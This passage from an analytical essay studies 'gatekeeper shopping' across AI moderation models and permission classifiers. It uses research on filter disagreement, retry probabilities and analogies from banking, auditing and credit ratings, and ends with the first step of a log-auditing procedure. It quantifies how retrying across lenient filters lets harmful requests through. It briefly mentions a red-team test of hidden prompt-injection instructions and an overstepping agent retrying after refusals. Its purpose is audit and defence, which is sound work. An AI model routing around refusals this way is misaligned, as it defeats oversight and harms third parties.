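The clearest case of different rules comes from psychotherapy. *AI Content Moderation in Therapy Conversations* (Kim, Wang and colleagues, 2026) ran 258 counselling transcripts through three moderation models, five times each, and took each model's majority decision. OpenAI's model flagged 2% as unsafe, Google's ShieldGemma 1% and Meta's Llama Guard 3 28%. The gap comes mostly from Llama Guard's category for specialised financial, medical or legal advice, which accounted for about 90% of its flags. Therapists give advice, so this category catches routine sessions that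 don't break the other two models' rules.

In the same study, all three models had a balanced accuracy between 0.51 and 0.53, where guessing gives 0.50. Balanced accuracy is the mean of the share of harmful items caught and the share of acceptable items passed, so it can hide large differences between models. Llama Guard missed 66% of the therapist responses that the annotators considered harmful, OpenAI's model missed 91% and ShieldGemma missed 97%. Llama Guard's figures also imply that it flagged about a third of the acceptable responses, so it barely separated harmful responses from acceptable ones. The annotators used OpenAI's category definitions, which may put the other two models at a disadvantage. They also disagreed on some of the transcripts they both labelled, with a kappa of 0.64.

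*Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026) compared three guardrails, which are models that screen prompts and answers, on 308,308 sentences from the web. The guardrails were the same size, so size couldn't explain any difference between them. MD-Judge and Alibaba's Qwen3Guard agreed fairly well, with a kappa of 0.604. Llama Guard's kappa was 0.340 with MD-Judge and 0.301 with Qwen3Guard. Among the sentences that passed four filters of the kind developers use to clean training data, 68.6% of Llama Guard's unsafe verdicts concerned intellectual property or privacy, while 75.1% of MD-Judge's concerned representation and toxicity. Qwen3Guard's most common categories were non-violent illegal acts and politically sensitive topics. The paper links the disagreement to the lists of harms on which developers trained each model, and these categories make that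 explanation convincing. The kappas may be different in a chat assistant, because web sentences aren't user requests.

Safety filters with similar overall flag rates can apply different rules. In *RAG-Safety-Bench* (2026), which tests AI systems that answer from retrieved documents, three safety judges flagged 14%, 17% and 20% of answers on average. Their pairwise kappas were only between 0.47 and 0.66, because each judge was more sensitive to some kinds of harm than to others. *Navigating the Sea of LLM Evaluation* (2026) compared four harm classifiers on several benchmarks and found even lower agreement, with most pairs having a kappa below 0.20. The paper suggests that the few pairs with higher agreement may agree because of shared training data or similar designs, not because they are right, in which case they would probably share blind spots too.

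Many gatekeepers compute a score and refuse anything above a cut-off. In *Model-Dependent Moderation*, Fasching and Lelkes (2025) generated more than 1.3 million sentences by combining 125 groups of people with standard hateful, positive and neutral phrases, and gave the same sentences to seven systems. Average scores for the hateful sentences ranged from 0.514 for Perspective to 0.943 for Mistral's moderation service. Fasching and Lelkes inferred from the systems' decisions that Mistral's service flags anything above 0.629 and OpenAI's anything above about 0.40. Mistral's service is very strict despite its higher cut-off because it scores nearly all the hateful sentences close to 1. An auditor who compared only the two cut-offs would probably misjudge which service is more lenient.

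Some of the differences in that study are too large to remove by changing the cut-offs. Mistral's service gave positive sentences about Ku Klux Klan members scores above 0.99, while OpenAI's gave them an average of 0.03. Mistral's service apparently reacts to the group's name and OpenAI's to what is said about the group, so the two seem to apply different rules. The sentences were built from templates and covered only hate speech, so the exact scores are weak evidence about how the services treat other material.

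Perspective's poor result on implied hate, by contrast, looks like a threshold problem. Hartmann and colleagues also calculated how often each service gives a randomly chosen hateful text a higher score than a harmless one. Perspective did so 82.9% of the time and Google's service only 65.0%. Perspective was thus better at telling the two apart, and missed more hateful texts only because its threshold was too high for this material. A lower threshold would catch more of them but would also wrongly refuse more harmless texts.

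Results still vary randomly when rules and thresholds are the same. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) ran each prompt with five random seeds, the numbers that start a model's random choices. At temperature 1, a setting that lets the model vary its wording, 12% to 24% of prompts, depending on the model, were refused in some runs and answered in others. At temperature 0, where the model should always choose the most likely next word, 5% to 12% still flipped. The AI judge that classified the answers caused some of these flips, including at least 9 of the 81 at temperature 0 for one model. The moderation models in the therapy study were steadier, and their results changed between runs for only a few transcripts.

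Chance also enters during training. *Algorithmic Arbitrariness in Content Moderation* (Gomez et al., 2024) shows that models which classify content equally well on average can give the same post conflicting labels because of choices as minor as the random seed used in training. Repeating a query doesn't reveal this randomness, since each finished model may give the same answer every time. The auditor can detect it only by comparing two models, and a shared written policy would not necessarily remove it.

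The test results help to tell the three sources apart. If the rules differ, the disagreements cluster in certain categories of harm. If only the thresholds differ, the stricter gatekeeper refuses everything the lenient one refuses, and more. If the cause is randomness between runs, a gatekeeper disagrees with its own earlier decisions, and the auditor should measure how often this happens before interpreting its disagreements with others.

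### Languages, regions and interfaces

One model can act as several gatekeepers if its decisions depend on how the request arrives. In *There is No War in Ba Sing Se*, a paper for a 2026 security conference, Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues collected more than 700,000 replies from 15 models. They translated 1,118 sensitive statements into 13 languages and queried the online models from 12 countries. They counted a reply as moderated if it was a refusal or was evasive, misleading or heavily hedged.

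The models differed most on particular topics. Claude 3.5 Haiku moderated 54.4% of replies to statements about sexuality chosen for Germany, while GPT-4.1 moderated 6.9%. This gap was the widest in the study, so it isn't typical. Language had a smaller effect overall, with moderation rates ranging from 22.44% for Portuguese to 33.84% for Zulu. Location mattered in some cases. Gemini 2.5 Flash moderated German political statements over 50% of the time when the query came from India and about 29% when it came from Brazil.

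The broad definition of moderation makes these figures hard to apply to refusals. The researchers' own classifier found evasive or hedged replies 53.92% of the time, while two general-purpose AI judges found them about 16% of the time. The researchers also sent each query only once, so comparisons between small groups of statements are noisy. A sensible audit would include every language and hosting region that requesters can use, and repeat the items in each.

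Much of the same team then compared websites with programming interfaces (APIs) in *Dual Standards* (Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues, 2026). In October 2025, they put 100 sensitive statements to Gemini and ChatGPT through both interfaces and concluded that the websites are consistently stricter. With GPT-4o as the AI judge, the website's reply was more moderated in 18% of cases for both products, while the API's reply was more moderated in 9% of cases for Gemini and 13% for ChatGPT. With Claude Haiku 4.5 as the judge, the ChatGPT figures were 78% for the website and 5% for the API.

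The human annotators found almost no such difference. They judged the website's reply more moderated for 6 Gemini statements and the programming interface's reply more moderated for 4. For ChatGPT, the numbers were 3 and 1. With a single reply per statement, a difference of two statements could easily be due to chance. The study is therefore weak evidence that websites refuse more. It is much better evidence that auditors should have people check a sample of an AI judge's decisions.

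### Human committees disagree as well

Replacing the classifiers with people wouldn't eliminate the disagreement. The best-known measurement comes from NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, which had two separate committees judge the same 166 papers in 2014. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) reports that both committees accepted 22 papers, both rejected 101, and they disagreed on the other 43. That gives a kappa of 0.33, about the same as between Llama Guard and MD-Judge.

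One committee accepted 43 papers and the other accepted 44. If acceptance by either committee had been enough, 65 papers would have been accepted. The conference repeated the experiment on a larger scale in 2021. Beygelzimer and colleagues reported that the committees disagreed on 23% of papers, and estimated that about half the accepted papers would change if the process were run again.

Conference reviewing is a harsh comparison because committees must choose among many papers of similar quality and reject most of them. Those papers are more like the borderline requests in an AI deployment than the plainly dangerous ones. But the reviewers were experts who had the same instructions and more time for each paper than any approver has for a permission prompt. When Stranisci and colleagues asked two annotators whether they would remove each of 500 sentences, many of them chosen because the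 automated systems disagreed, the annotators agreed on 85%, with a kappa of only 0.46. A company that adds a second human approver for borderline cases should expect the two approvers to differ often, and should test both on the same items as the software.

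## Calculating what a free choice of gatekeeper lets through

An auditor who has measured each gatekeeper's miss rate can use a short calculation to estimate how many harmful requests get through when requesters can try every gatekeeper. The simplest calculation assumes that the gatekeepers' errors are independent and that everyone who is refused keeps trying until a gatekeeper approves or none is left. In practice, gatekeepers share some errors and some people give up, so the result is usually closer to an upper bound than to a forecast.

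### The chance of at least one approval

A gatekeeper with miss rate q refuses a harmful request with probability 1 − q. If n such gatekeepers decide independently, they all refuse it with probability (1 − q)^n. The chance that at least one approves is therefore 1 − (1 − q)^n. With a miss rate of 5%, this chance is 23% for five gatekeepers, 40% for ten and 64% for twenty.

A designer can also use the formula to calculate the highest miss rate each gatekeeper can have. To keep the total at 5% with ten gatekeepers, each one may miss only about 0.5% of harmful requests, a tenth of what a single gatekeeper could miss.

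If the miss rates differ, the formula becomes 1 − (1 − q₁)(1 − q₂)…(1 − qₙ). For example, four strict gatekeepers that each miss 1% and a lenient one that misses 30% together let through 33%. Halving the miss rate of all four strict gatekeepers lowers this only to 31%, while halving the lenient gatekeeper's miss rate lowers it to 18%.

A requester who knows which gatekeeper is lenient will start there and succeed on the first attempt 30% of the time. Trying the other four after a refusal adds less than three percentage points. In this deployment, nearly all the harm comes from the requester's first choice of gatekeeper, before there is any refusal to record.

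### When gatekeepers miss the same requests

Some harmful requests are easier to get past a filter than others. If 5% of harmful requests get past every gatekeeper and the other 95% get past none, each gatekeeper has a miss rate of 5%, and the combined miss rate is also 5%, however many gatekeepers there are. Most real systems fall somewhere between this case and one where the gatekeepers' errors are independent.

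The table shows the share of harmful requests that at least one gatekeeper approves when each gatekeeper misses 5% of them. The correlation measures how closely two gatekeepers' verdicts on the same harmful requests match. For gatekeepers with equal miss rates, it equals Cohen's kappa on the harmful items. The two middle columns assume that each request has its own chance of approval and that these chances follow a beta distribution, a common model for quantities between 0 and 1.

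| Gatekeepers | Independent | Correlation 0.2 | Correlation 0.5 | Identical verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 5 | 23% | 17% | 11% | 5% |
| 10 | 40% | 24% | 14% | 5% |
| 20 | 64% | 32% | 17% | 5% |

The middle columns are only a guide, because different patterns of misses can produce the same correlation. If one harmful request in ten has a 50% chance of getting past each gatekeeper and the rest have no chance, the correlation is about 0.47, but at most 10% of harmful requests can get through, however many gatekeepers there are.

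An auditor with item-by-item test results doesn't need to assume anything about correlation. The share of harmful items that at least one of two gatekeepers approves is q₁ + (1 − q₁)r, where q₁ is the share the first approves and r is the share of the first one's refusals that the second approves. Suppose provider 1 at the fictional Penmarrow Assays misses 4% of harmful protocol questions, and provider 2 answers a third of those that provider 1 refuses. Then 36% of the harmful questions get an answer. For each additional gatekeeper, the auditor measures the approval rate among items that all the previous ones refused, and adds the newly approved items to the total.

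Language models share many errors. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong answers each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. Pairs of more accurate models agreed on their errors more often, even when the models came from different companies.

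The same paper simulated up to 20 employers who each used a randomly chosen model to rank the same applicants and interviewed the top quarter. With 20 employers, about 20% of applicants got no interview, compared with 0.3% if the rankings had been independent. Some employers may have drawn the same model, which would explain part of the gap. Shared errors reduced the advantage of applying to many employers, but most of it remained, since about 80% of applicants got at least one interview, compared with 25% at any single employer.

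A legal benchmark shows why that advantage matters so much for gatekeeper shopping. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the best of 15 models answered 90.5% of questions correctly, and at least one model was right on 98.4%. Someone who wanted correct answers couldn't reach 98.4% because they wouldn't know which model was right on each question, and a majority vote of all 15 scored only 84.3%. A gatekeeper shopper doesn't have this problem because an approval is easy to recognize.

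AI systems probably agree less on safety decisions than on factual questions. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found that the forecasting errors of three leading models had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. Forecasts depend largely on what the models have learned, and developers train them on much of the same material. Refusals also depend on rules that each company writes. In one comparison of harm classifiers, most pairs had a kappa below 0.20. An auditor who assumed a correlation of 0.77 between safety filters would probably underestimate how many requests at least one of them would let through.

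The same uncertainty affects repeated attempts at one gatekeeper. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs, a testing company, to try to hijack coding agents with instructions hidden in material the agents read. The testers ran 72 scenarios ten times each. Against OpenAI's agent with its automatic reviewer switched on, 42 of 720 attempts succeeded (5.83%). If every attempt had the same chance, about 45% of the scenarios would succeed at least once in ten tries. But the 42 successes could also come from as few as 5 scenarios (7%) or as many as 42 (58%). This uncertainty would arise with any product, and testers can remove it by reporting how many scenarios succeeded at least once. OpenAI has since updated the reviewer, so the 5.83% rate may be out of date.

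### Real verdicts on 1,053 dangerous commands

Anthropic's experiment with paid testers shows how often people and the permission classifier each missed a dangerous command, and how often both missed the same one. People refused 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands and the classifier refused 937. The classifier alone refused 800 and people alone refused 6, so both refused 137 and neither refused 110. If approval from either had been enough, 916 commands (87.0%) would have passed. If approval from both had been necessary, 110 (10.4%) would have passed. These two totals are calculated from Anthropic's counts and don't describe how Claude Code works.

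If the errors had been independent, the results would have been nearly the same, at 87.9% and 9.5%. The correlation between the two sets of verdicts was about 0.09, so overlap in errors explains very little. The 87.0% is high because people missed so much.

The order in which the two gatekeepers decide doesn't change that total, but it does affect how often the second would approve what the first refused. People approved 800 of the 937 commands that the classifier refused (85%), so sending the classifier's refusals to a person could undo most of them. The classifier approved only 6 of the 143 commands that people refused (4%), so sending those refusals to the classifier would undo very few.

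Testers also became more lenient during a session, refusing about 17% of the dangerous commands early on but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's rate stayed flat. If approval from either the tester or the classifier were enough, at least about 95% of dangerous commands would get through at that later stage. A requester could therefore get a more lenient review from the same person by waiting until that person has reviewed many prompts.

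### What a refusal tells the next gatekeeper

A refusal is evidence about whether a request is harmful. After a refusal, Bayes' rule multiplies the odds that the request is harmful by the rate at which the gatekeeper refuses harmful requests, divided by the rate at which it refuses legitimate ones.

Suppose 2% of requests are harmful, so the odds that a request is harmful are 2 to 98. If each gatekeeper refuses 90% of harmful requests and 5% of legitimate ones, a refusal multiplies those odds by 18. After one refusal the odds are 36 to 98, which means 27% of refused requests are harmful. After a second, independent refusal they are 648 to 98, which means 87% of requests refused twice are harmful.

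The table follows 100,000 requests through three such gatekeepers, on the assumption that all refused requesters try again.

| Gatekeeper | Harmful requests arriving | Legitimate requests arriving | Harmful share | Harmful requests approved | Legitimate requests approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2,000 | 98,000 | 2% | 200 | 93,100 |
| Second | 1,800 | 4,900 | 27% | 180 | 4,655 |
| Third | 1,620 | 245 | 87% | 162 | 233 |

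Each gatekeeper approves 10% of the harmful requests that reach it, but soon hardly any legitimate requests are left to approve. The second gatekeeper approves about 26 legitimate requests for each harmful one, while the third approves only 1.4.

This calculation quantifies Sah and Stiglitz's rule for choosing between requiring one gatekeeper's approval and requiring every gatekeeper's. A second attempt is worth allowing unless the harm from a harmful approval is more than 26 times the benefit of a legitimate one. For a third attempt, the limit is 1.4 times.

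The 27% is the harmful share of all refused requests. It is also the harmful share of requests reaching the second gatekeeper only if harmful and legitimate requesters are equally likely to try again. If every harmful requester persists but only one legitimate requester in five does, 65% of the requests arriving there are harmful. If every legitimate requester persists but only 30% of the harmful ones do, the figure is 10%. Either is possible. For example, a biologist whom a filter has wrongly refused may be more determined than someone who was idly testing the limits. An auditor would have to examine a sample of real resubmissions to find the actual share.

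The 87% also assumes that the gatekeepers' errors are independent. If two gatekeepers refuse the same legitimate requests, perhaps because both react to the name of a pathogen, the second refusal adds little information. If their verdicts are always identical, it adds none, and the share stays at 27%.

### Banks that lend to each other's rejected applicants

The same problem arises in bank lending. *Credit-Worthiness Tests and Interbank Competition* (Broecker, 1990) models banks that use imperfect, independent tests to judge whether applicants will repay. As the number of banks grows, a larger share of applicants passes at least one test, so the average creditworthiness of those who get loans falls.

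Shaffer (1997), in *The Winner's Curse in Banking*, builds on this model with banks that can't tell a new applicant from one whom another bank has refused, and proves that the expected loan loss rate rises with every bank that joins the market. With the numbers from the Bayes example, if two gatekeepers each receive half of the new requests and all of the other's refusals, 3.6% of the requests each one sees are harmful, rather than 2%. The public's requests would look more harmful to each gatekeeper than they really are, and neither could tell which requests the other had already refused.

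Shaffer then looked for the effect in American data from 1986 to 1995. A new bank should suffer most, because everyone the existing banks have refused can apply to it. In their first year, new banks wrote off less than average, presumably because loans take time to fail. From the third to the sixth year, they wrote off about twice the share of their loans that mature banks did. By the same reasoning, a provider newly added to a company's gateway may attract an unusually bad mix of requests at first, so its early traffic deserves a closer look.

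A second test covered nearly 3,000 mature banks in over 300 metropolitan areas in 1990. Banks with more local rivals had higher loan losses, but each extra rival mattered less than the one before, which fits Shaffer's expectation that applicants eventually stop applying. The pattern held for commercial loans but not consumer loans, possibly because consumer lenders already relied on the same credit bureau records.

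This evidence is suggestive but not strong. The number of banks and the other local factors explained less than 2% of the variation in losses. Shaffer acknowledges that the data can't rule out other causes, such as looser lending standards where competition is intense. Areas with more banks also had faster growth in household income, so some of the extra lending may have been useful.

Shaffer calculates that if 20 banks each use a separate test that is 90% accurate, 88% of bad borrowers will get a loan from at least one of them. A single test shared by all the banks would produce the same loss rate if it were only 53% accurate. But this comparison covers only losses. The shared test would also turn away 47% of good borrowers, almost all of whom would find a lender if the banks tested separately.

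*Searching for Approval* (Agarwal, Grigsby and colleagues, 2024) had better data, because it matched about 1.3 million American mortgages with credit records that showed how often each borrower had applied. A borrower with five credit inquiries was about 49% more likely to default in a given year than an otherwise similar borrower with one. Lenders didn't have this information about risk, because credit bureaus hide recent applications from them so that people can compare offers.

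From these patterns, the paper estimates that strong applicants pass almost all lenders' checks and weak applicants pass 19%. If the checks are independent, as the model assumes, a weak applicant who tries five lenders has a 66% chance of getting a loan. Dividing borrowers into just two types is a simplification, so the 19% is best treated as a rough average.

Agarwal and colleagues also checked borrowers whom lenders almost never refuse. In this group, those who made more inquiries got lower interest rates, as expected if they were comparing prices. Borrowers who searched more paid more only where refusals were common. This makes it much more believable that the main result is explained by refusals rather than by some general trait of people who shop around.

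### Buyers who distrust a lenient certifier

In other markets, people who need an approval don't always go to the most lenient source. Lerner and Tirole explain why in *A Model of Forum Shopping* (2006). A company that wants others to adopt its technology can choose who certifies it. A tougher certifier is less likely to approve the technology, but its endorsement persuades more buyers.

Chiao, Lerner and Tirole (2005) set out the model in three steps in *The Rules of Standard Setting Organizations*. First, the company chooses a certifier and may offer concessions such as cheaper licences. Second, the certifier learns the technology's hidden quality and decides whether to endorse the technology. Third, users decide whether to adopt it. A user's benefit is a + b + c, where a is the strength everyone can see, b is the hidden quality and c is the value of the concessions.

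The certifier endorses the technology if a + b + c + απ is at least zero, where π is the company's profit and α is the weight the certifier gives it. A certifier with a higher α will endorse technologies of lower quality. Users know α, and they adopt an endorsed technology only if the average technology that such a certifier would endorse is worth having. The company therefore picks the certifier with the highest α whose endorsement will still persuade users to adopt.

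For example, suppose hidden quality is equally likely to be anything from −10 to 10, ignoring concessions. If the visible strength is −2, the company can use a certifier that endorses anything with a hidden quality above −6. The average hidden quality of what it endorses is then 2, just enough to offset the visible weakness, and 80% of proposals pass. A weaker proposal, with a visible strength of −6, needs a certifier that requires a hidden quality above 2 and passes only 40%. If users adopted anything with an endorsement, the company would choose a certifier that endorsed everything.

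Chiao and colleagues tested the model on nearly 60 bodies that set technical standards. As the model predicts, bodies that favoured the technology's owners demanded fewer concessions from them, and owners of more mature technologies used friendlier bodies. The study measured the bodies' rules, not what users believed, so it supports the part of the model about distrust only indirectly.

When a filter approves a request for information, there is usually no one in the buyer's role. The requester both chooses the gatekeeper and uses the answer, which is just as useful if it comes from a lenient provider. The people whom the answer might harm cannot reject the approval. A requester with harmful aims therefore gains nothing from a strict gatekeeper to offset the higher chance of refusal, and the limit in Lerner and Tirole's model no longer applies.

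Actions differ from text because somebody else often has to accept the result. If an agent chooses a lightly checked route to change a user's files, the user bears the loss and so has a reason to insist on a better check. A payment system could reject an agent's order unless a particular gatekeeper had approved it. The company that runs the deployment can also act as the buyer by dropping a provider whose approvals it doesn't trust, though it needs to know which provider approved what. Designers can create this kind of buyer wherever one system carries out what another has approved. This is much harder with text, because the requester can use an answer as soon as they have read it, without anyone else having to accept it.

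### What another attempt costs

In Agarwal and colleagues' model, a borrower searches again if the cost is no more than the chance of approval multiplied by the gain. A borrower with approval probability p therefore behaves like one who is sure of approval but whose search cost is 1/p times as high. The paper estimates that one more search costs about $1,800 over five years, on average. With a 19% chance of approval, applying again makes sense only if approval would be worth more than about $9,300.

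For a request to an AI model, the threshold is tiny. If an attempt costs one cent and has a 5% chance of success, it is worth making for any answer worth more than 20 cents. Shaffer lists what eventually stops loan applicants, including fees, paperwork and delays that can make a buyer lose the house. Almost none of these apply to software. A gateway can send the same text to the next provider in moments, without the requester doing anything. Anthropic says that recovering from a wrong refusal in Claude Code takes "a single retry". This helps legitimate work, but an agent that is overstepping can retry just as easily.

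People face some deterrents that software doesn't, such as having to open another account or risking the loss of the one they have. Even modest reluctance greatly reduces the share of harmful requests that get through. With 20 independent gatekeepers that each miss 5%, 64% of harmful requests get through if everyone persists. If one requester in ten gives up after each refusal, 33% get through. If half give up after each refusal, under 10% do.

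Making every attempt more burdensome would discourage legitimate requesters and might not deter harmful ones. Mortgage applicants faced a high cost for each search, yet those who searched most were still the most likely to default. A cap on attempts limits even the most determined requester. With a 5% miss rate and at most three independent attempts across all gatekeepers, no more than about 14% of harmful requests get through. Claude Code has a similar cap within a session, sending the decision to a person after three denials in a row.

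## Telling from the records whether anyone is shopping

Miss rates and correlations show how much a persistent requester could get through, but not whether anyone is trying. An auditor has to read the logs to find that out, and the most obvious signs of gatekeeper shopping in them also have innocent explanations.

A gatekeeper may have a high approval rate because it is lenient or only because it receives easier requests. Suppose staff at the fictional Penmarrow Assays ask the assistant 3,000 questions in a month and choose the provider from the menu each time.

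| | Routine questions | Share approved | Sensitive questions | Share approved | Overall approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provider 1 | 1,800 | 99% | 200 | 40% | 93.1% |
| Provider 2 | 600 | 99% | 400 | 80% | 91.4% |

Provider 2 approves sensitive questions twice as often as Provider 1, but its overall approval rate is lower because it receives more of them. If the gateway had assigned questions at random, a fifth of each provider's questions would have been sensitive, and the overall approval rates would have been 87.2% for Provider 1 and 95.2% for Provider 2. An auditor who relied on the logged rates would tighten Provider 1, even though it is already stricter on sensitive questions.

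An approval that follows a refusal is just as ambiguous, because the log entry looks the same whether the second gatekeeper wrongly approved a harmful request or corrected a wrong refusal. Researchers who study bank examiners, company auditors and credit-rating agencies have faced these problems for decades, and auditors of AI systems can borrow several of their methods.

### Bank examiners who take turns

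American banks have some choice of regulator because they can operate under a state or a national charter. A simple comparison of strict and lenient regulators would therefore partly reflect differences between the banks they oversee. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2014) avoids this problem by using a 1994 law that makes state and federal examiners take turns inspecting the same state-chartered bank every 12 or 18 months, so the bank can't choose between them. Both apply the same rules and rate the bank on the same scale, from 1 (sound) to 5 (extreme concern). The bank's condition doesn't determine whose turn it is, so a consistent gap between the two sets of ratings must come from the examiners.

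The paper's 2013 version covers examinations from 1996 to 2010. Federal examiners made 62% of the downgrades, and 69% of the downgrades to a rating of 3 or worse. State examiners made 55% of the upgrades. A typical bank's rating therefore got worse after federal examinations and recovered somewhat after state ones. Federal and state examiners differed most on the rating for management, where examiners have the most discretion.

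State examiners may know local banks better, so the study checked later outcomes to see whether they had been right. States with relatively lenient examiners had more bank failures, and banks that the two sides disagreed about more were more likely to end up in severe distress. State examiners were more lenient where unemployment was high and where their agencies had less money and fewer skilled staff. The study found no evidence that corruption explained the leniency.

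The true gap is probably somewhat larger, because banks tidied up their accounts before a federal visit. The sample also included only banks rated 1 or 2 at their last examination, so it provides little evidence about how examiners treat banks already in trouble. A random sample of AI requests has a similar weakness, because it will contain few of the dangerous requests an auditor cares about most.

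When examiners rotate on a fixed schedule, the records can show how lenient examiners are but not whether banks shop for lenient ones, because banks can't choose their examiner. The study does find some evidence of choice in banks' decisions about which states to enter or move to, which were related to how lenient the state's examiners were.

### Auditors and the opinion a company avoided

A company's auditor gives an opinion on its accounts, and an unfavourable one may warn investors that the company could fail. Managers can try to avoid an unfavourable opinion by replacing the auditor, which accountants call opinion shopping. Several American studies compared the old auditor's last opinion with the new auditor's first one. They found no general improvement and concluded that opinion shopping doesn't work.

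Lennox (2000), in *Do companies successfully engage in opinion-shopping?*, reached the opposite conclusion with British data. The earlier studies had left out companies that kept their auditors and had averaged together companies that changed auditors for different reasons. Lennox compared the opinion a company received with the one it would probably have received if it had made the opposite choice about whether to change auditors. Nobody can observe that second opinion, so he predicted it from similar companies that had made that choice.

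His American follow-up, *Opinion Shopping and Audit Committees* (2002), sets out the method:

1. Estimate how the chance of an unfavourable opinion depends on a company's last opinion, its finances and whether it has just changed auditor. Lennox had 828 dismissals and 18,445 cases in which a company kept its auditor.
2. Use the estimates to give every company two probabilities of an unfavourable opinion, p₀ if it keeps its auditor and p₁ if it hires a new one.
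3. Test whether companies are likelier to dismiss their auditor when p₀ − p₁ is larger.

In 142 of the dismissals (17.1%), the company was less likely to get an unfavourable opinion from the new auditor than from the old one, and Lennox counts these as opinion shopping. Changing auditors lowered the chance of an unfavourable opinion by an average of 18 percentage points in these cases and raised it by 1.7 points in the other dismissals. Because the second group is much larger, the average over all dismissals hides most of the first group's benefit.

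The 17.1% measures who stood to gain rather than their motives, so a company that wanted lower fees and happened to get a more lenient auditor would count as a shopper. But the 142 dismissals also differed from the rest in two ways that a wish for lower fees alone wouldn't explain. Half of them came within 28 days of the end of the financial year or after it, compared with 85 days for the others. Managers dismissing an auditor that late would have had a better idea of what the auditor was going to write. Audit committees, the board members who oversee the audit, approved 37.8% of these dismissals and 64.7% of the others.

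Even successful shopping isn't always harmful. In an earlier study of British bankruptcies, Lennox (1998) found that managers changed auditors to avoid unfavourable reports, but also that new auditors were less accurate because they knew the company less well. He concluded that switching auditors this way is not necessarily against investors' interests. Likewise, an auditor of AI systems who shows that somebody avoided a refusal still has to ask whether the refusal was right.

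The level at which the auditor looks also matters. Garcia Osma, Gill-de-Albornoz Noguer and colleagues (2022), in *Opinion-shopping*, applied Lennox's method to Spanish companies. They found successful shopping between audit firms but not between partners of the same firm, although a Chinese study had found it between partners. The equivalent for AI would be to test separately for switching between providers and between one provider's models.

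### Credit ratings, where the judges may bend

A company that sells bonds usually pays an agency to rate how safe they are. In *Ratings Shopping and Asset Complexity*, Skreta and Veldkamp (2009) model a seller who can see several ratings privately and publish only the best. Every agency in the model is honest, and its ratings are right on average. The published ratings are still too high, because the seller picks the rating with the most favourable error.

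This bias grows with the number of agencies. If their errors are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ, the higher of two ratings exceeds the true quality by about 0.56σ on average, and the highest of five exceeds it by about 1.16σ. For simple assets, σ is small and sellers do better to publish every rating, since more information reassures buyers. Once assets are complex enough for the ratings to differ substantially, they do better to hide the worse ones. In an AI deployment, too, every gatekeeper's own records could look sound, and the bias would appear only when an auditor combined them.

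Agencies may also relax their standards to keep customers, which economists call catering. Griffin, Nickerson and Tang (2013), in *Rating Shopping or Catering?*, tried to distinguish shopping from catering using collateralised debt obligations (CDOs), bundles of debt that banks sold in slices before the 2008 financial crisis. If sellers shop among honest agencies, a slice with top ratings from both Moody's and S&P should be safer than a slice with only one top rating, whose seller may have hidden the other agency's worse rating. Investors seem to have believed this, since they demanded a yield about 0.04 to 0.05 percentage points higher on slices that only one of the two agencies had rated.

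The investors were wrong. Among 2,790 CDOs, the odds of a formal default event for those rated by only one of the two agencies were 0.28 times the odds for those rated by both. After adjusting for the risk investors saw at the time of sale, the ratio was 0.37.

Griffin and colleagues then examined 716 CDOs for which they had both agencies' assumptions. The agencies' estimates of the probability of default differed by 30.3% on average, yet their published ratings nearly always matched. When Moody's model justified a top-rated slice 10% larger than S&P's model did, S&P allowed a slice about 7% larger than its own model justified. In the reverse case, Moody's allowed one about 3.5% larger than its own model justified. CDOs with larger adjustments were later downgraded more, so the agencies were probably not correcting their models with better information.

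Other research suggests shopping. Benmelech and Dlugosz found in *Credit Rating Crisis* (2009) that slices with only one rating were more likely to be downgraded. Griffin and colleagues reply that this analysis covered the securities inside CDOs rather than the CDOs themselves, and that its data stopped in January 2008, before many of the downgrades. Their own comparison is not decisive, because only 11.1% of their CDOs were rated by just one of the two agencies. The adjustments are stronger evidence, and make catering the better explanation for CDOs. But catering depends on shopping, because an agency has no reason to relax its standards unless its customers can go to another agency.

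AI logs can mislead anyone monitoring them for shopping. If a provider loosened its rules because it was losing customers over refusals, the logs would show fewer refusals and less switching. Shopping would appear to have declined, even though it had led the provider to change its rules. An auditor can catch this by giving each provider the same test items at regular intervals.

Corporate bonds offer clearer evidence of shopping, of a kind that involves no refusal. In *Do Bond Issuers Shop for Favorable Credit Ratings?*, Kronlund (2020) compared how favourably each agency had rated a company's existing bonds, then looked at which agencies rated its next bond. According to the paper's internet appendix, when a new bond had only one rating, the most favourable agency was 11.5 to 18.2 percentage points more likely than the least favourable to have provided it. The lower estimate adjusts for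 yearly changes in each agency's popularity. For bonds with two ratings, there was no clear difference.

Kronlund also found that companies often delayed less favourable ratings until after the bond sale. Bonds with flattering ratings were more likely to default, though buyers partly protected themselves by demanding higher yields. His method is especially useful for AI systems because it can detect shopping in the first choice of gatekeeper. It needs only a measure of each gatekeeper's leniency and a record of who chose which gatekeeper.

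The same dispute is now under way over private credit, meaning loans made outside banks and public markets. Insurers increasingly hold securities with private-letter ratings, which an agency shows only to the issuer and a few investors. These holdings grew from $46 billion in 2018 to $481 billion in 2025, according to Columbia University research reported by Private Equity Wire. The researchers concluded that the ratings systematically understate risk, according to Bloomberg's *Inflated 'Private' Ratings Mask Credit Risk, Columbia Study Says* (2026). KBRA, a rating agency with an interest in the outcome, has criticised their methods. People familiar with the work of the Financial Stability Board told Bloomberg that international regulators there also worry that firms seek several ratings and use the best (carried by Insurance Journal, 2025).

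An earlier comparison by American insurance regulators shows how hard such figures are to interpret. The regulators looked at 109 securities that had moved to private ratings by 2023. The DESK's *Rules & Ratings* reports that nearly all the private ratings were higher than the regulators' own assessments, by an average of 2.74 notches, or steps on the rating scale. Easier cases can't explain the gap, because both sides assessed the same securities. But owners had the most to gain from moving the securities on which the two sides differed most, so the average probably overstates how lenient private ratings are in general. KBRA also says the regulators retracted the report.

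### A procedure for AI logs

These studies suggest four steps for an auditor who can see several gatekeepers' records.

1. Link requests that seek the same outcome, by account, by similarity of meaning and by effect.
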